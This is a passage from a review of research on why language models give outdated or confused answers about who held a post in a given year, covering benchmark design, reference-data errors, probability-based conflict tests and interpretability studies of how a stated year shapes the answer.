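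A simpler explanation is that the model had learned only that Lokomotiva was a Croatian club and produced the name of one of Croatia's best-known coaches. Bilić led the national team from 2006 to 2012. The single published answer fits both explanations, so the Moscow connection is possible but unproven.

Further questions to the same model could help show whether it named Bilić because of his nationality or because the two clubs share a name. If it also named him as coach of Osijek or Rijeka, two other Croatian clubs, nationality would be the more likely reason. If it named him as coach of Lokomotiv Plovdiv, a Bulgarian club, the shared name would be more likely. Asking about "Lokomotiva Zagreb" instead of "NK Lokomotiva" would also make the Croatian club easier to distinguish from the Russian one.

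When an unmatched name appears on the timeline of a similar club, the match is evidence of a confusion only if that club resembles the one in the question more than chance would predict, for example in its name. Bilić has also coached in Turkey, England, Saudi Arabia and China, so a large enough search will find him on some timeline whatever the question was. Counting every such match as a confusion would repeat the problem with the Medicaid limits.

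Unmatched answers therefore include real confusions between similar subjects, guesses based on nationality or fame, and names with no evident source. Elbadry and colleagues do not separate these within their confabulation category, so its size is only an upper limit on how often the models made something up about a fact that had changed.

### Errors in the reference record

All of this assumes that the timeline is right, but Wikidata's editors do not update every entry promptly. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) built a set of 1,400 factual questions, 557 of them from Wikidata, to estimate the size of AI models. In an audit, about 75% of the questions about organisations' headquarters had outdated reference answers, including those for Roku and Vista Outdoor.

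The 75% shows that one type of entry can be mostly out of date in a database that is reliable elsewhere, so checking the entries for prime ministers would not be enough to establish that those for owners or chairpersons are current. The figure is not an estimate for office-holders or for Wikidata as a whole, because Li chose many subjects for their obscurity and editors probably give less attention to a company's address than to a country's prime minister.

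Roku moved from Los Gatos to San Jose, California. As with an outdated list of presidents, grading against a record that ends with Los Gatos would mark the old answer correct and the right one wrong. In Elbadry and colleagues' scheme, "San Jose" could even count as a confabulation. The newer a model's training text, the more this kind of error would lower its score.

If a timeline of Lokomotiva's coaches lacked Tokić, a model that named him for 2018 would appear to have made up a coach. If the timeline lacked Prskalo, Tokić would become a neighbour of Tomić, and the count of neighbour errors would rise even though the model's answers had not changed. A wrong date does less harm to questions about the middle of a long spell. Leaving out transition years removes some of the harm near a handover, but this does not work if the date is wrong by several years.

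The 73 tests that Elbadry and colleagues ran on their labeling program can catch mistakes in the matching, but they cannot reveal that a coach is missing from Wikidata. Finding errors in the record itself requires comparing it with another source. Feng did this for two of the three Medicaid limits and found that the sources agreed in 101 of 102 cases. Both models did worst on the third limit, the standard for parents, which had no second source, so some of their apparent errors there could be faults in the reference values.

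A small check can miss many wrong reference answers. The final check of norregel included 37 questions from the main set, and none had a wrong reference answer. The 95% upper limit for the error rate is still 9.5%, which would mean about 80 wrong reference answers among the unchecked questions. That limit is higher than the 6.5% rate at which Opus 5.5 wrongly gave an outdated value.

Researchers can save time by checking unmatched answers first, since missing holders and outdated entries are most likely to show up there. But they also need to check a random sample of the answers marked correct. Otherwise they will find right answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the record, but miss outdated answers, like "Los Gatos", that were marked correct because the record was outdated too.

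## Whether the model also holds the right answer

Matching a wrong answer to the timeline shows that it names a real holder, but not whether the model could also have named the right one. For example, Timotheus Höttges succeeded René Obermann as chief executive of Deutsche Telekom on 1 January 2014. Two models might both name Obermann for 2018, one because it learned nothing about Höttges and the other because it learned of the appointment but still ranks Obermann higher. The first model needs new information, from a search or more training, while a better question may be enough for the second.

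Researchers had already drawn this distinction for factual errors in general. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) separates errors a model makes because it does not encode the correct answer from errors it makes even though it does. To study the second kind, *HACK* (2025) starts with questions that a model can answer and then changes the prompt to cause mistakes, for instance by adding a story about two students preparing for a test. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues apply the distinction to positions whose holders have changed.

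### Two conditions and a filter

They call the second case parametric temporal conflict. "Parametric" means that both names come from the model's parameters, with no document supplying either. Let *q* be an undated question, such as "Who is the CEO of Deutsche Telekom?", and let *c* be a cue that places the question in the later holder's term. The model has a conflict if both of these conditions hold:

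P(earlier holder | *q*) > P(later holder | *q*)

P(later holder | *q*, *c*) ≫ P(earlier holder | *q*, *c*)

The model is more likely to name the earlier holder when the question has no date, and much more likely to name the later holder when it has one. Adding a date can therefore recover the later holder's name.

To test this, the researchers supplied both names and calculated how probable each was as the model's answer. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A name's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' probabilities. Averaging keeps long names from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable name. In their calculations, the researchers relaxed the definition's "much more probable" to "more probable" by any margin.

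A model that knows neither name could meet both conditions by chance, since one of two improbable names usually scores higher than the other. The researchers therefore kept a record only if the later holder scored at least −3 on the dated question, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 5%.

With invented scores, the Deutsche Telekom record might look like this:

| Question | René Obermann | Timotheus Höttges |
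|---|---|---|
| Who is the CEO of Deutsche Telekom? | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| As of 2018, who was the CEO of Deutsche Telekom? | −2.2 | −1.5 |

Obermann leads by 0.5 without the date, and Höttges leads by 0.7 with it. Because the leader changes and Höttges's dated score of −1.5 passes the filter, the record is a conflict. If the dated scores were −3.9 for Obermann and −3.4 for Höttges, Höttges would still lead, but the filter would remove the record. If they were −1.3 for Obermann and −1.5 for Höttges, the record would pass the filter but would not be a conflict, because Obermann would lead both with and without the date.

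The filter can pass a name to which the model gives a very low probability, because the later parts of a name are often easy to predict from the first. Suppose a name has four tokens, the first with a probability of 0.01% and the other three with 95% each. The average log-probability is −2.3, which passes, although the probability of the whole name is about one in 12,000. A well-known name might also pass even if the model hasn't connected it to the post. Scoring some people who never held the post would show how often that happens.

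### Four models and 8,746 handovers

The benchmark consists of 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata. They involve 3,583 heads of government, 2,391 head coaches, 2,381 chairpersons, 208 chief executives and 183 heads of state. The earlier holder must have served at least 180 days, and the next holder's term must begin within 60 days of the end of the earlier one. Many of the posts are obscure because Wikidata's "head of government" includes mayors. For example, the benchmark includes more than one place called Fântânele, a Romanian village name. A program checked the dates and labels. Hossain and colleagues also released 200 records for checking by hand, but had no results from that check to report.

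They tested four base models, because training a model to chat could obscure what it had learned from text.

| Model | Earlier holder leads, undated question | Records that pass the filter | Conflicts among those records | Later holder restored by a date | Later holder restored by an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% (101) | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% (248) | 78% | 28% |
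| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% (481) | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% (596) | 81% | 19% |

The last two columns are percentages of the conflicts. The date was a short prefix, such as "In 2018:", before the undated question. The instruction was to answer with "the current, most up-to-date fact".

The date prefix's success is less surprising given how conflicts were defined. A record counted as a conflict only if the model had already switched to the later holder when the question began "As of 2018". The prefix therefore tests whether a second dated wording has the same effect, and in 19–39% of conflicts it did not. On comparison records without a conflict, the same name stayed ahead 93–98% of the time, so the prefix did not reorder names indiscriminately.

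One reason the instruction did worse may be that the later holder in a record is often not the current one. A published example pairs Nicolas Sarkozy with François Hollande as French head of state. The current answer for all four models was Emmanuel Macron, who took over in 2017, so an instruction to be current gives no reason to favour Hollande over Sarkozy. The undated question has the same problem, because a model that ranks Sarkozy above Hollande might still correctly answer "Macron" if it could answer freely.

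Before filtering, heads of state produced the most conflicts, from 6.6% to 23.5% of records, depending on the model. This makes sense if a conflict can occur only when a model has learned both names, since presidents get more coverage than mayors. In the paper's figures, sport ranks first for Mistral and Llama, although the paper states that politics ranks above business and sport in every model.

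The models seldom had conflicts over the same facts. Before filtering, their lists of conflicts contained 209, 318, 524 and 642 records, and only six records were on all four. Conflicts therefore depend heavily on the model, and one model's list would be a poor predictor of another's. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38. The researchers take this as a sign that having similarly recent training text matters more than having the same design. But longer lists overlap more by chance. Random lists of these lengths would share about 39 and 8 records respectively, so both pairs overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance.

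### How often a date changes the order

The earlier holder led in 53–54% of undated questions, close to the 50% expected by chance. Adding a date changed the balance only slightly. For Llama, the later holder led in 46.0% of undated questions and 50.5% of dated ones.

That small net change combines movements in both directions. In 7.3% of all records, the date moved Llama's preference from the earlier holder to the later one. Since the later holder's total rose by only 4.5 points, the date must have moved about 2.8% of records the wrong way. The same calculation for the other models, with all figures before filtering, gives:

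| Model | Moved to the later holder | Moved to the earlier holder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% | 2.8% |

Every date in the test fell within the later holder's term, so a movement to the earlier holder cannot reflect correct use of the date. These movements show how often a change of wording reorders two names for other reasons, such as a near tie. In the smallest model, they were almost as common as movements to the later holder, the supposed recoveries, so many of its unfiltered conflicts could be accidents of wording. The filter removed about half of those conflicts. In Mistral and Llama, movements to the later holder were more than twice as common as movements to the earlier one, which is much better evidence that these models had linked the later name to the later date.

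Even for these two models, recoverable answers account for only a small part of the preference for earlier holders. Where the earlier holder led without a date, adding the date put the later holder ahead in 5% of records for the smaller Qwen model, 7% for the larger, 11% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In the remaining records, some of the models may also have known the later holder and failed to use the date, but the test gives no evidence of this.

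### When the models write their own answers

Choosing the better of two supplied names is easier than producing one. Hossain and colleagues also let each model write freely on 32 to 87 conflicts that they had set aside for testing. The table shows how often each holder's name appeared.

| Model | Undated: earlier holder | Undated: later holder | With date prefix: earlier holder | With date prefix: later holder |
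|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3% | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 21% | 26% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Most answers named somebody else or gave no name, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Telling the models to be current also failed to produce the later name consistently, as did directly changing their internal activity. With the date prefix, Llama scored the later holder higher in 81% of conflicts but gave that name in only 1% of written answers.

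The models named the earlier holder almost as rarely, at most 10% of the time when given no date, even though these are the records on which they supposedly give an outdated answer by default. The larger Qwen model named the later holder twice as often. A higher score for the outdated name than for the other candidate is therefore poor evidence that the model would give an outdated answer.

Base models only continue text, so they may have learned a name even if they don't write it. The Vietnamese provinces provide better evidence that the right answer can be recovered in ordinary use, because many models gave the new name only when the reform was mentioned.

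The researchers say that their rates do not estimate how often conflicts occur in practice. They drew their records from handovers rather than from questions that people ask, so every question concerns a post that changed hands, and village mayors far outnumber presidents. The rates also depend on the filter. Llama's rate is 10.3% with the threshold they used, −3, but 13.9% with −2 and 8.7% with −4. Adding dates to questions corrected 61–81% of outdated answers, but those figures cover only records that the researchers had already identified as conflicts with the help of both names. Users would not see the same improvement across all outdated answers, and the researchers' attempt to detect conflicts automatically failed.

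### Asking the same question in other words

Scoring supplied names requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not offer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs only the model's answers. After a wrong answer, they ask the question again in equivalent wordings that add no hints. If any rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a "confabulation".

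Their second label, "confabulation", would cover a model that names Obermann for 2018 in response to every wording, even though Obermann did run the company, though not in that year. The label also depends on which wordings the researcher tries. Adding a wording can change a "confabulation" to an "illusion" but never the reverse, so the rate of "confabulations" is an upper limit on how often no wording would produce the right answer. Kim and colleagues found that about ten wordings gave much the same labels as thirty.

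For questions about office-holders, one right answer in ten may be too low a bar. Suppose a model has learned the names of a club's five coaches but not their dates, and guesses independently each time. It has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, which would be enough to count the answer as accessible. This is a realistic worry because, for the median "illusion" in the study, only 17% of wordings produced the right answer from a Gemma model and 13% from a Llama model. Checking whether the right name comes up more often for its own years than for others would help to rule out guessing.

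A date cue such as "As of 2018" adds information to a question that had no date, so the new version does not count as an equivalent wording. If the question already states the year, a researcher can keep the year and vary the rest of the wording.

### Asking for the date, or for the next name

Other tests change which part of the fact the model has to supply:

| Question | Supplied | The model must provide |
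|---|---|---|
| Who ran Deutsche Telekom in 2018? | A date | A name |
| When did Timotheus Höttges run Deutsche Telekom? | A name | Dates |
| Who ran Deutsche Telekom right after René Obermann? | A neighbouring name | A name, from the order alone |

In their 2025 study of temporal robustness, Wallat and colleagues used the second form of question to check answers to the first. They took 10,000 dated facts from Wikidata and counted how many each model got right in both forms. GPT-4 answered 31.4% correctly in the first form but only 16.5% in both, a drop of 47%. For the other five models, the drop was between 55% and 68%.

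A model that answers both the ordinary question and its reverse correctly has probably linked the name with its dates. Failing the reverse question is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the reverse often requires a whole term, such as 2009 to 2017, while the ordinary question requires only a name for one year. Scoring date answers is also unreliable. GPT-4's loss was 45% by the most lenient of the study's three measures and 73% by the strictest, which requires the exact reference text.

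The study reversed questions to find out how many right answers models still hold. To learn whether a model that gave a wrong name also holds the right one, a researcher would have to reverse the question after an error. For example, if a model names Mario Tokić as NK Lokomotiva's coach in 2018, the researcher could ask when Goran Tomić coached the club. An answer of 2017 to 2021 would suggest that the model had the right name and dates but failed to use them. Because the question implies that Tomić coached the club, the researcher should also ask about Slaven Bilić, who never did. If the model gives dates for Bilić too, its dates for Tomić are weak evidence that it held the right answer.

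When the answers to the two forms contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave Fiorentina as the footballer Bernardo Corradi's team in 2006, then correctly answered that he had never played for Fiorentina. In another, a model correctly gave the Nobel Prize in Physics as Yoichiro Nambu's award in 2008, then wrongly answered that he had never received it.

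The third form of question tests order without dates. In *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences to complete, such as "Meteora was released by Linkin Park immediately after", where the expected answer is the album *Hybrid Theory*. The dataset covers 66 sequences of albums, films, people and other things. Six small open models scored between 0.95% and 3.63%. On a sample of 100 sentences, GPT-4 scored 36% and Claude 3 Opus 20%.

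The very low scores are little evidence of what the small models had learned. A prompt with "immediately after" could just as well be completed with "a world tour", and scores rose when the researchers gave examples or limited the possible answers. The right answer also depends on what counts as part of the sequence, as it does with caretaker coaches. Linkin Park released a remix album, *Reanimation*, between the two records, so the expected answer is right only if remix albums don't count.

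*Temporal Referential Consistency*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, compares order and dates more directly. One pair of questions is about the historian Jaroslav Pelikan's employer right before Concordia Seminary and his employer right before January 1949, when he joined the seminary. The answer to both is Valparaiso University. After seeing three examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 36.4% of the time when the question gave the neighbouring name and 25.4% when it gave the date. It got 19.2% right both ways, so about 17% were right only with the name and 6% only with the date. Some of this advantage may come from the name itself, which gives the model an extra clue about the part of Pelikan's career in question. The gap narrowed to about four points when the examples included worked reasoning.

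In an apparently opposite result, Wallat and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the correct year for 77% of historical events but was worse at saying which of two events came first. It was right 57% of the time for events a year apart and 70% for events ten years apart, where guessing would give about 50%. Those pairs were mostly unrelated events, so the model had to recall two dates and compare them. Consecutive holders of a post, by contrast, are often named in the same sentence. A model could learn the order from "Höttges succeeded Obermann" and still not be able to tell which of them held the post in 2018.

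## How a model selects one holder among several

A model that has learned of both Obermann and Höttges still has to choose between them. "Chief executive of Deutsche Telekom" describes both men, so only the year can separate them. If the year has too little influence, the model may give another name it associates with the post, often an earlier or later holder. This explanation assumes the model has learned several holders. It doesn't cover the many unmatched answers that small models give about obscure clubs and companies.

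### How an answer's probability changes with the year

Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured how closely models connect an answer with its dates. Their dataset, TimeStress, contains 2,003 well-known facts from Wikidata, each of which held for more than three years and ended before 2021. They tested 18 models from 2024 with up to 70 billion parameters. Nine were base models, and the other nine were their instruction-tuned versions.

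Each test keeps the question and the answer the same and changes only the date. One text is "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama", and another replaces 2011 with 1998. The researchers checked whether the model gave "Barack Obama" a higher probability with 2011 than with 1998.

Some facts hold for four years and others for four centuries, so they measured distance relative to the length of the fact's period:

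α = (midpoint of the date − midpoint of the period) / length of the period

This quantity is the relative position. It lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for dates inside the period and outside that range for incorrect dates. The researchers set it to exactly 0.5 in size for transition years. For Obama's presidency, which lasted eight years with its midpoint in January 2013, it works out as follows:

| Year in the question | Relative position | Status |
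|---|---|---|
| 1998 | −1.82 | Incorrect |
| 2008 | −0.57 | Incorrect |
| 2011 | −0.19 | Correct |
| 2017 | 0.5 | Transitional |
| 2018 | 0.68 | Incorrect |

Averaged over all facts and models, the answer's probability was highest inside the period and fell gradually on both sides, with no sharp drop at the edges. A model would therefore typically give "Barack Obama" a lower probability for 2018 than for 2011, but a higher one than for 1998.

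Transition years scored well above incorrect years, partly because the answer is right for part of such a year. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that another reason is that text mentions a fact most often in connection with the years when it began and ended. If they are right, a handover year such as 2017 would be strongly linked to both the outgoing and the incoming president, which would make neighbouring holders especially easy to confuse.

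The five best models preferred the correct date in 72–83% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Even the models with fewer than 500 million parameters did better than chance. A stricter measure counts a fact only if the model prefers every correct date to every incorrect one. The best model by this measure, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, succeeded on about 10% of facts when the dates were whole years, and on 6% when the test also included months and exact days. Most other models stayed below 2%.

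An average fact has about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates at each level of precision, which makes roughly 800 comparisons per level, and the model fails the fact if it gets even one wrong. The 6% therefore does not mean that the model knew only 6% of the facts. But some of the failures are strange. On facts where a model got at least 95% of the comparisons right, the incorrect dates that still beat a correct one were at least one full period length from the period's midpoint in 28% of cases, and at least three in 9%. For Obama, three lengths would mean a year before 1990.

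The other 72% of errors were less than one length from the correct period. The tested dates extend five lengths in each direction, so at most about a fifth of the incorrect dates lie that close. Errors are therefore much more common near the correct period than far from it, though some occur at every distance.

TimeStress also contains no dates after 2020, which leaves 36 incorrect years before Obama's presidency and only three after it. For recent facts, the test therefore mostly measures whether models connect a later holder with dates that are too early, as they would in the successor error of naming Obama for 1998.

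### From one answer to several

TimeStress compares two years for one name, while a model answering a question has to compare several names for one year. A model can do the first perfectly and still get the second wrong. Suppose it gives these probabilities, which are invented, when asked for the American president:

| Year in the question | George W. Bush | Barack Obama |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 60% | 5% |
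| 2010 | 48% | 40% |

Bush's name is more probable for 2006 than for 2010, and Obama's is more probable for 2010 than for 2006, so the model would pass both comparisons. But its most probable answer for 2010 is still Bush, a predecessor error, because changing the year doesn't shift the probabilities enough to rank Obama above him.

The gradual fall in probability may explain why the wrong name would often be a neighbour. In 2010, Bush had been out of office for one year and Bill Clinton for nine. If both names followed the average curve from similar peaks, Bush's would have kept more of its probability. A more famous name could still be more probable than a closer one, because the curve doesn't show how high each name's probability peaks.

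Length of service might matter too. The relative position of a date *t* years after a *d*-year term is about ½ + *t*/*d*. Four years after leaving, someone who served for sixteen years is at 0.75, and someone who served for four is at 1.5. On the average curve, the longer-serving holder would therefore remain a likely wrong answer for more years. This is only a prediction, because Ammar Khodja and colleagues did not check whether the fall in probability depends on the length of the period or just on the number of years elapsed.

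### What the training text may explain

Models may give outdated answers because their training data contains more text about the earlier holder. Hossain and colleagues call this the frequency-recency hypothesis in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They compared models of different sizes and families, but left for future work the more direct test of following one model through its training.

One of their results does fit the hypothesis. In the three larger models, conflicts, where the model favors an outdated name until a date is added, were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. Only Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as having a more recent cutoff, still had a substantial rate for handovers from 2022 to 2024. We would expect this if conflicts arise mainly when the training text mentions the new holder, but still less often than the old one. But the results compare different posts and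 different models, so something else could produce the same pattern.

A related explanation is that some changes get very little coverage. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appear near a year, or near a word such as "former" or "since", in Dolma, an open collection of training text. A quarter of their test facts had about 41 such mentions or fewer, and another quarter had more than 903. They used the counts to check their method of detecting changed facts, not to explain which name a model gives. The counts also combine all holders of a post, and none of the six models was trained on Dolma. The counts therefore show how uneven dated coverage is, but not whether models favor the holder with more mentions.

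The evidence for averaging, which Dhingra and colleagues described in 2021, is better because they changed the training and measured the result. They trained two versions of T5 on news from 2010 to 2018, one with year labels and one without, and nine more on a single year's news each. The single-year models did best on questions about their own year. Their scores fell as the questions moved away from that year, and fell further for later years than for earlier ones. The period covered by the training text therefore affects which answers a model gets right.

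The comparison also depended on how long an answer stayed correct. The model trained on all years without labels did better on long-lasting answers and worse on those that held for less than five years. The single-year models showed the opposite pattern. Averaging should produce this result, because a long-serving holder dominates a mixture of several years but has no such advantage within a single year. The researchers also read questions that the labelled model got right and the unlabelled model got wrong. They found that the unlabelled model often gave a name more prominent in the training period, but did not report how often.

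For questions that state no year, the training text may also determine what the model treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared OLMo2's use of tense with counts from its published training data, which came in two stages, a large general collection followed by a smaller, more carefully selected one. In phrases such as "In 2015 there was" and "In 2025 there will", the data switched from past to present or future tense at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The smaller OLMo2 model's switch moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024.

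That directly compares word counts with a model's behaviour, but for verbs, not names. None of these studies counted the mentions of an old and a new holder and checked whether the model gave the more frequent name. Open training data such as OLMo2's would make this possible. A stronger test would be to add text about the newer holder, retrain the model and see whether its answer changed.

### Following the year through a model

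Other researchers have looked inside models to find out how a stated year changes the answer. For example, a model is given the text "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and has to continue it with a team. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer of the model adds to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream. The models in these studies have between 26 and 42 layers.

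A layer has two parts. The first, attention, copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so "Ronaldo" can receive information from "2020" but not from "played for". The second, usually called an MLP, is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

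Activation patching tests which of these vectors affect the answer. Researchers run the model once with the year 2020, where the answer is Juventus, and once with 2010, where it is Real Madrid. They then copy one vector from the first run into the same place in the second. If this makes Juventus more likely relative to Real Madrid, the copied vector contained information about the year that affects the answer. A related method, attention knockout, blocks a chosen token's attention to the year and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes.

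### Two routes for the year

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, by Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, applies these methods to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt follows five completed examples, begins with the year and ends just before the answer.

The knockouts show that the year affects the answer in two ways. The right answer becomes less probable if the subject's tokens ("Cristiano Ronaldo") cannot read the year in the early and middle layers, or if the final token ("for") cannot read it from the middle layers onward. Blocking the rest of the relation ("played") makes little difference.

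In the first route, the year changes the subject's vector. Copying this vector from the 2020 run into the 2010 run raises the logit of the 2020 team and lowers that of the 2010 team. The average logit of the subject's other teams barely changes, so the vector favours one team instead of making all of them more likely. The change in the vector is mostly specific to the subject. Replacing it with the average change that the same two years made to other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect.

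Parts of the attention mechanism called heads then carry information from the subject's vector to the final token. Which heads do this depends on the relation in the question (team, employer or position). Removing the information that the most relation-sensitive heads had taken from the subject changed the model's top choice in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for similar heads chosen at random.

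In the second route, the final token reads the year directly. Transferring only this information from one run to the other recovered 37–49% of the difference between the two answers. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers stopped the final token's MLPs from responding to the transferred information. So the final token first reads the year itself, and its MLPs later turn it into a preference for one team.

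Niwa and colleagues tested how the routes combine by measuring the right answer's lead over another holder, in logits, with each route open or closed. The gain from a route is how much it adds to the lead when no other token can read the year. The separate gains added up to nearly the gain with both routes open, within 5% in three models and 7% in the fourth. Together the routes provided 69–90% of the year's full effect. Blocking the first did not strengthen the second, so neither seems to be a backup for the other.

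For questions about positions such as political offices, 64–75% of the combined gain came through the subject, compared with only 20–46% for questions about sports teams. The researchers don't know why.

Adding up gains in this way also suggests how a temporally shifted answer could arise:

lead with the year = lead without the year + gain from the year

Suppose that with no year available, a model favours Real Madrid over Juventus by 1.5 logits, perhaps because its training data contains much more about Ronaldo's time at Real Madrid. If the year 2019 adds 1.1 in favour of Juventus, Real Madrid still leads by 0.4 and the model gives the wrong team. This happens even though the year favours Juventus through both routes. If the initial preference were only 0.8, the same gain would produce the right answer.

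These numbers are invented. Niwa and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they included only questions that the models answered correctly. When a model answers wrongly, the gain from the year might be unusually small, the initial preference might be unusually large, or the year might favour the wrong holder. Their measurements compare holders within one timeline, so they don't show how the model rules out people who never held the post.

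### A different result in chat models

Elbadry and colleagues also patched vectors between prompts that differed only in the year, using the chat versions of six models. They measured recovery, where 1 means a single copied vector fully restores the right answer's lead and 0 means it has no effect.

| Model | Highest recovery at the subject | Highest recovery at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.06 | 0.94 |
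| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.01 | 0.86 |

In Llama-2 and Mistral, the year's influence moves to the subject around the middle of the model. In Llama-2, copying the year's vector restores the right answer up to layer 15 but has almost no effect from layer 19 onward. In the other four models, copying the subject's vector has almost no effect at any layer.

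The important result is the near-zero recovery at the subject. The high recovery at the last token is less informative because, in the last four models, it occurs at the final layer, where almost all of the computation is over. Copying the last token's vector there nearly copies the answer itself, so recovery close to 1 is almost guaranteed.

This conflicts with the two-route account, because Niwa and colleagues found a clear effect through the subject in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Elbadry and colleagues attribute the difference between their own models to the chat format. In the last four models, a few extra tokens mark the start of the assistant's reply, and the year's information could collect there instead of at the subject. The same explanation might reconcile the two studies, since Niwa and colleagues gave their models plain text to complete. But the studies also differ in their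 questions and model versions, and Elbadry and colleagues did not report running one model with and without the extra tokens, which would be a simple way to test the explanation.

### Patching a date into an undated question

For each conflict, Hossain and colleagues copied the last token's vector from a question with a date into one without a date, then checked which of the two names scored higher. At each model's best layer, the later holder overtook the earlier one in 72–85% of cases.

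The patch had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers, then became effective quite suddenly. The most effective layers were 22 to 27 in the two Qwen models, 23 to 31 in Llama and 18 to 31 in Mistral, counting from zero. Each range ends at the last layer, which was also the most effective layer in Llama.

The researchers conclude that the preference for the outdated name is located in the upper layers. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, for the same reason as with the chat models. The dated question already favours the later holder in all these cases by definition, so a vector copied from its last layers contains a nearly finished choice. The patch shows where the result of the choice has become available at the last token, but the model could have made much of the choice earlier, for instance in the subject's vector.

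### Pushing the answer towards another holder

Patching replaces a whole vector, while steering adds a fixed change to it. Hossain and colleagues measured how adding a date to a question changed the last token's vector, and averaged this change across many conflicts. They then added a multiple of this average, which they call a direction, to the vector for the undated question. For comparison, they added a random direction of the same size. The table shows how often the later holder overtook the earlier one.

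| Model | Date direction, all conflicts | Random direction, all conflicts | Date direction, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 25.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.7% | 17.7% | 53.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 31.2% | 35.6% |

The date direction worked 29–62% of the time and random directions 18–31%, but the gap varied widely between models. In the larger Qwen model, the date direction worked more than three times as often as a random one, while its advantage was only five percentage points in Mistral and seven in Llama. The comparison also favours the date direction somewhat, because the researchers built it and chose its strength using the same conflicts on which they tested it. The results in the last column avoid this problem because they come from subjects the researchers had set aside, but they include no random direction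 for comparison.

A random push reversed the order of the two names in up to a third of conflicts, so many of these pairs must have been almost tied. On the new subjects, steering also changed which name led in 15–22% of the comparisons that had no conflict to fix.

Hossain and colleagues also applied the same direction in one of the first few layers, where copying the dated question's vector changed at most 9% of answers. On the new subjects, the later holder then overtook the earlier one in 45–67% of conflicts in the Qwen and Mistral models, more often than with steering in the upper layers. In Llama, the rate was the same at both layers. Steering can therefore change the answer at a layer where the date normally has almost no effect yet, so successful steering does not show where the model selects the holder.

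Elbadry and colleagues had a similar problem with a direction they computed from questions about heads of government. The direction was the difference between the model's average vector when it gave an outdated name and its average vector when it gave a correct one. They tried both removing this direction from the model's vectors and adding more of it.

Removing it changed none of Llama-2's 300 answers and fewer than 10% of the answers from three other models. Adding it lowered the outdated holder's logit in all five models tested, by between 1.7 and 6.5, while the current holder's logit stayed about the same or rose. In Llama-2, the outdated name's logit fell by 3.5, which divides its odds against the current name by about 33.

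The researchers say the direction represents "holder competition", meaning how strongly other holders were in contention, partly because of how it affected other kinds of answer. When the model's original answer was correct, adding the direction lowered that answer too, and in three of the five models it raised the logits of past holders. When the original answer was an unmatched name, the current holder gained in four of the five. The direction therefore doesn't specifically correct outdated answers.

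A simpler possibility is that adding any large enough vector lowers the score of whichever name ranks first, which would favor the other names. The added vector was as long as the model's average vector, so the change was very large. The researchers tried the opposite direction, which lowered the scores of both the outdated and the current holder. This suggests that the effect depends on the direction, but a comparison with random vectors of the same length would be better evidence. They also acknowledge that such interventions can work through pathways that a model doesn't normally use.

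The two steering studies are therefore compatible with competition between holders, but they don't establish how it normally works. The evidence for the two routes is stronger on this point because much of it comes from blocking information the model was already using. However, it covers only correct answers. Hossain and colleagues did study preferences for outdated answers, but only between two names they supplied.

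The missing experiment is to trace how a model processes two dated questions about the same subject, one it answers correctly and one it answers with a predecessor or successor. If the year affected the wrong answer much less than the right one, the problem would be in how the model uses the date. If it affected both equally, the more likely cause would be an initial preference for the wrong name, as the explanations based on training text predict.

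## Whether confidence or internal signals tell outdated answers from invented ones

When a user asks a model who coaches a football club, the answer doesn't show whether the model learned the name years ago or made it up. Asking again might help, because the model should repeat a name it has learned but give different names if it is inventing them.

### Ten answers to one question

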